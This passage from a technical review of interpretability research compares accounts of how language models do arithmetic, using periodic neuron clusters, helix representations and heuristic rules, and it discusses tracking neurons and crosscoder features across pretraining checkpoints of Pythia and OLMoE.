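The 28 neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's output weights align with waves of the same period as its activations. The two ways of sorting neurons agreed in a similar way in Chughtai and colleagues' S5 network. Setting all 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting only the rest of the layer to zero reduced accuracy to 86%, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers.

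#### Neurons that can multiply directly

A neuron in this model can multiply more directly than a ReLU neuron. Its activation is SiLU(g) × u, where g and u are two weighted sums of its inputs and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number mainly through g and the other through u.

If g and u each carry one wave of the same frequency, the wave for the sum should account for between 25% of the activation's variance (when SiLU behaves like ReLU) and 50% (when it is nearly linear), compared with 10.9% for a ReLU neuron. Feucht and colleagues do not report this share. In ordinary addition, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in g and u, so the calculation would need adjusting.

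One neuron with a period of 2 resembles the sign neurons in permutation networks because it responds only when both numbers are even. Its activation is always negative, so setting the activation to zero changes the neuron's output on every prompt. For such neurons, the average activation is a more neutral replacement than zero.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The studies measure different things, so their percentages do not show which account explains more:

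| Account | Neurons examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: Nikankin and colleagues | 3,200 per operator in Llama3-8B | 91% match at least one rule |
| Helix: Kantamneni and Tegmark | 4,587 in GPT-J | Fitted pre-activations work about 75% as well as real ones |
| Periodic clusters: Feucht and colleagues | 28 in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy falls from 95% to 24% without them |
| Slow and fast waves: Zhou and colleagues | None individually | Removing waves from whole modules harms accuracy |

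None of these results is a fraction of variance explained, a measure that could distinguish some rules from waves. A neuron that follows a smooth wave with a period of 10 and peaks at numbers ending in 2 is most active on exactly those numbers, so it passes the test for a last-digit rule. A neuron that switches on only for those numbers also passes, but just 22% of its variance is at period 10. The periods 5, 3.33 and 2.5 each account for another 22%, and period 2 accounts for the remaining 11%. Similarly, a slow wave can pass the test for a range rule.

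Many of the heuristic labels are therefore compatible with waves. The two accounts differ mainly on how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe many independent rules that each raise the scores of plausible answers. In the Clock account, neurons at the same frequency have to be coordinated so that their outputs combine into the correct angle. In the examples that Feucht and colleagues plot, the outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector that points towards the correct remainder, which favours coordination in layer 18.

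That evidence does not cover all of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division. The helix accounts less completely for some other operations. In GPT-J, it was less effective than nine principal components on three of six tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

### Following arithmetic through pretraining

Nikankin and colleagues tracked the heuristic neurons through 13 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. Neurons in the final set gradually acquired their final labels. At each checkpoint, the neurons that already had those labels accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution from heuristic neurons. Accuracy fell to nearly zero at every checkpoint when the researchers removed, from each layer, 25 heuristic neurons that matched the prompt.

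Rules of this kind were therefore important throughout the period studied, but they first appeared before it. Nikankin and colleagues started at step 23,000 because it was the first checkpoint where the model did arithmetic well, so their curves cannot show whether the neurons acquired their roles before the model could calculate. Checkpoints 10,000 steps apart would also miss short lags between the two.

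Pythia is also a limited test case. On these prompts, the final model answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly. The same model answered 77.2% of additions correctly when Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions and used numbers below 100, so the prompt can strongly affect which ability a study examines.

Fu and colleagues examined the embeddings throughout a pretraining run. In their transformer, the Fourier peaks and a linear classifier's ability to read remainders both increased smoothly, without the abrupt change seen in grokking. This study concerns embeddings, so it does not show when neurons began to use the waves.

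#### Studies beyond arithmetic

In other tasks, a model's overall organisation can stay stable while individual neurons change roles. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines 36 checkpoints of OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Neuron importance rankings at the first and last pretraining checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.337. Yet throughout, the neuron sets overlapped 48 to 50 percentage points more within a subject area than across areas. A study that follows only the final model's neurons would miss the neurons that did the same job earlier in training.

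Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoid relying on individual neurons. They train a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. For three models with about a billion parameters each, the list had 16,384 features. They then estimate how much removing each feature would harm the model's grammar at each checkpoint, and divide by the total across checkpoints:

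share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / Σ |effect at each checkpoint|.

In Pythia-1B, a feature that detects the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, so it mattered most early on. A feature for nouns formed from verbs had shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82. The method can therefore detect features that a model later stops using. However, the shares give only relative importance, so a feature can score close to 1 at one checkpoint even if its effect there is tiny.

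### What replaces each step

| Step | Replacement in language models | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| List the candidates | Selected periods, hand-written rules or features learned by another network | Assurance that the list is complete |
| Assign neurons to candidates | Overlap between prompts, fitted pre-activations or alignment of output weights | A common scale and a separate ρ(ab) share |
| Decide whether a candidate counts as learned | Classifiers and activation patching | A full comparison with the logits an algorithm predicts |
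| Date its appearance | A few checkpoints, often starting after the ability appears | The onset and any short lag between layers |
| Remove or keep it | Changes to whole neurons, modules or subspaces on selected prompts | Confidence that the change leaves other functions intact |

The method can keep some of its original precision for sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Because 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all divide 100, waves with these periods in a and in b are exactly orthogonal over the 10,000 input pairs. A researcher could therefore calculate the original fractions of variance for Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons. This would separate waves in a + b from waves in a − b, except at period 2, where the two are identical because a + b and a − b are always both even or both odd.

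Researchers could run the same calculation on every neuron at every saved checkpoint of an open model such as Pythia, including checkpoints from before the model could add. The calculation would not explain the part of the activity that depends on a number's overall size, because a straight line is not orthogonal to the waves. The results would apply only to the prompt wording used.
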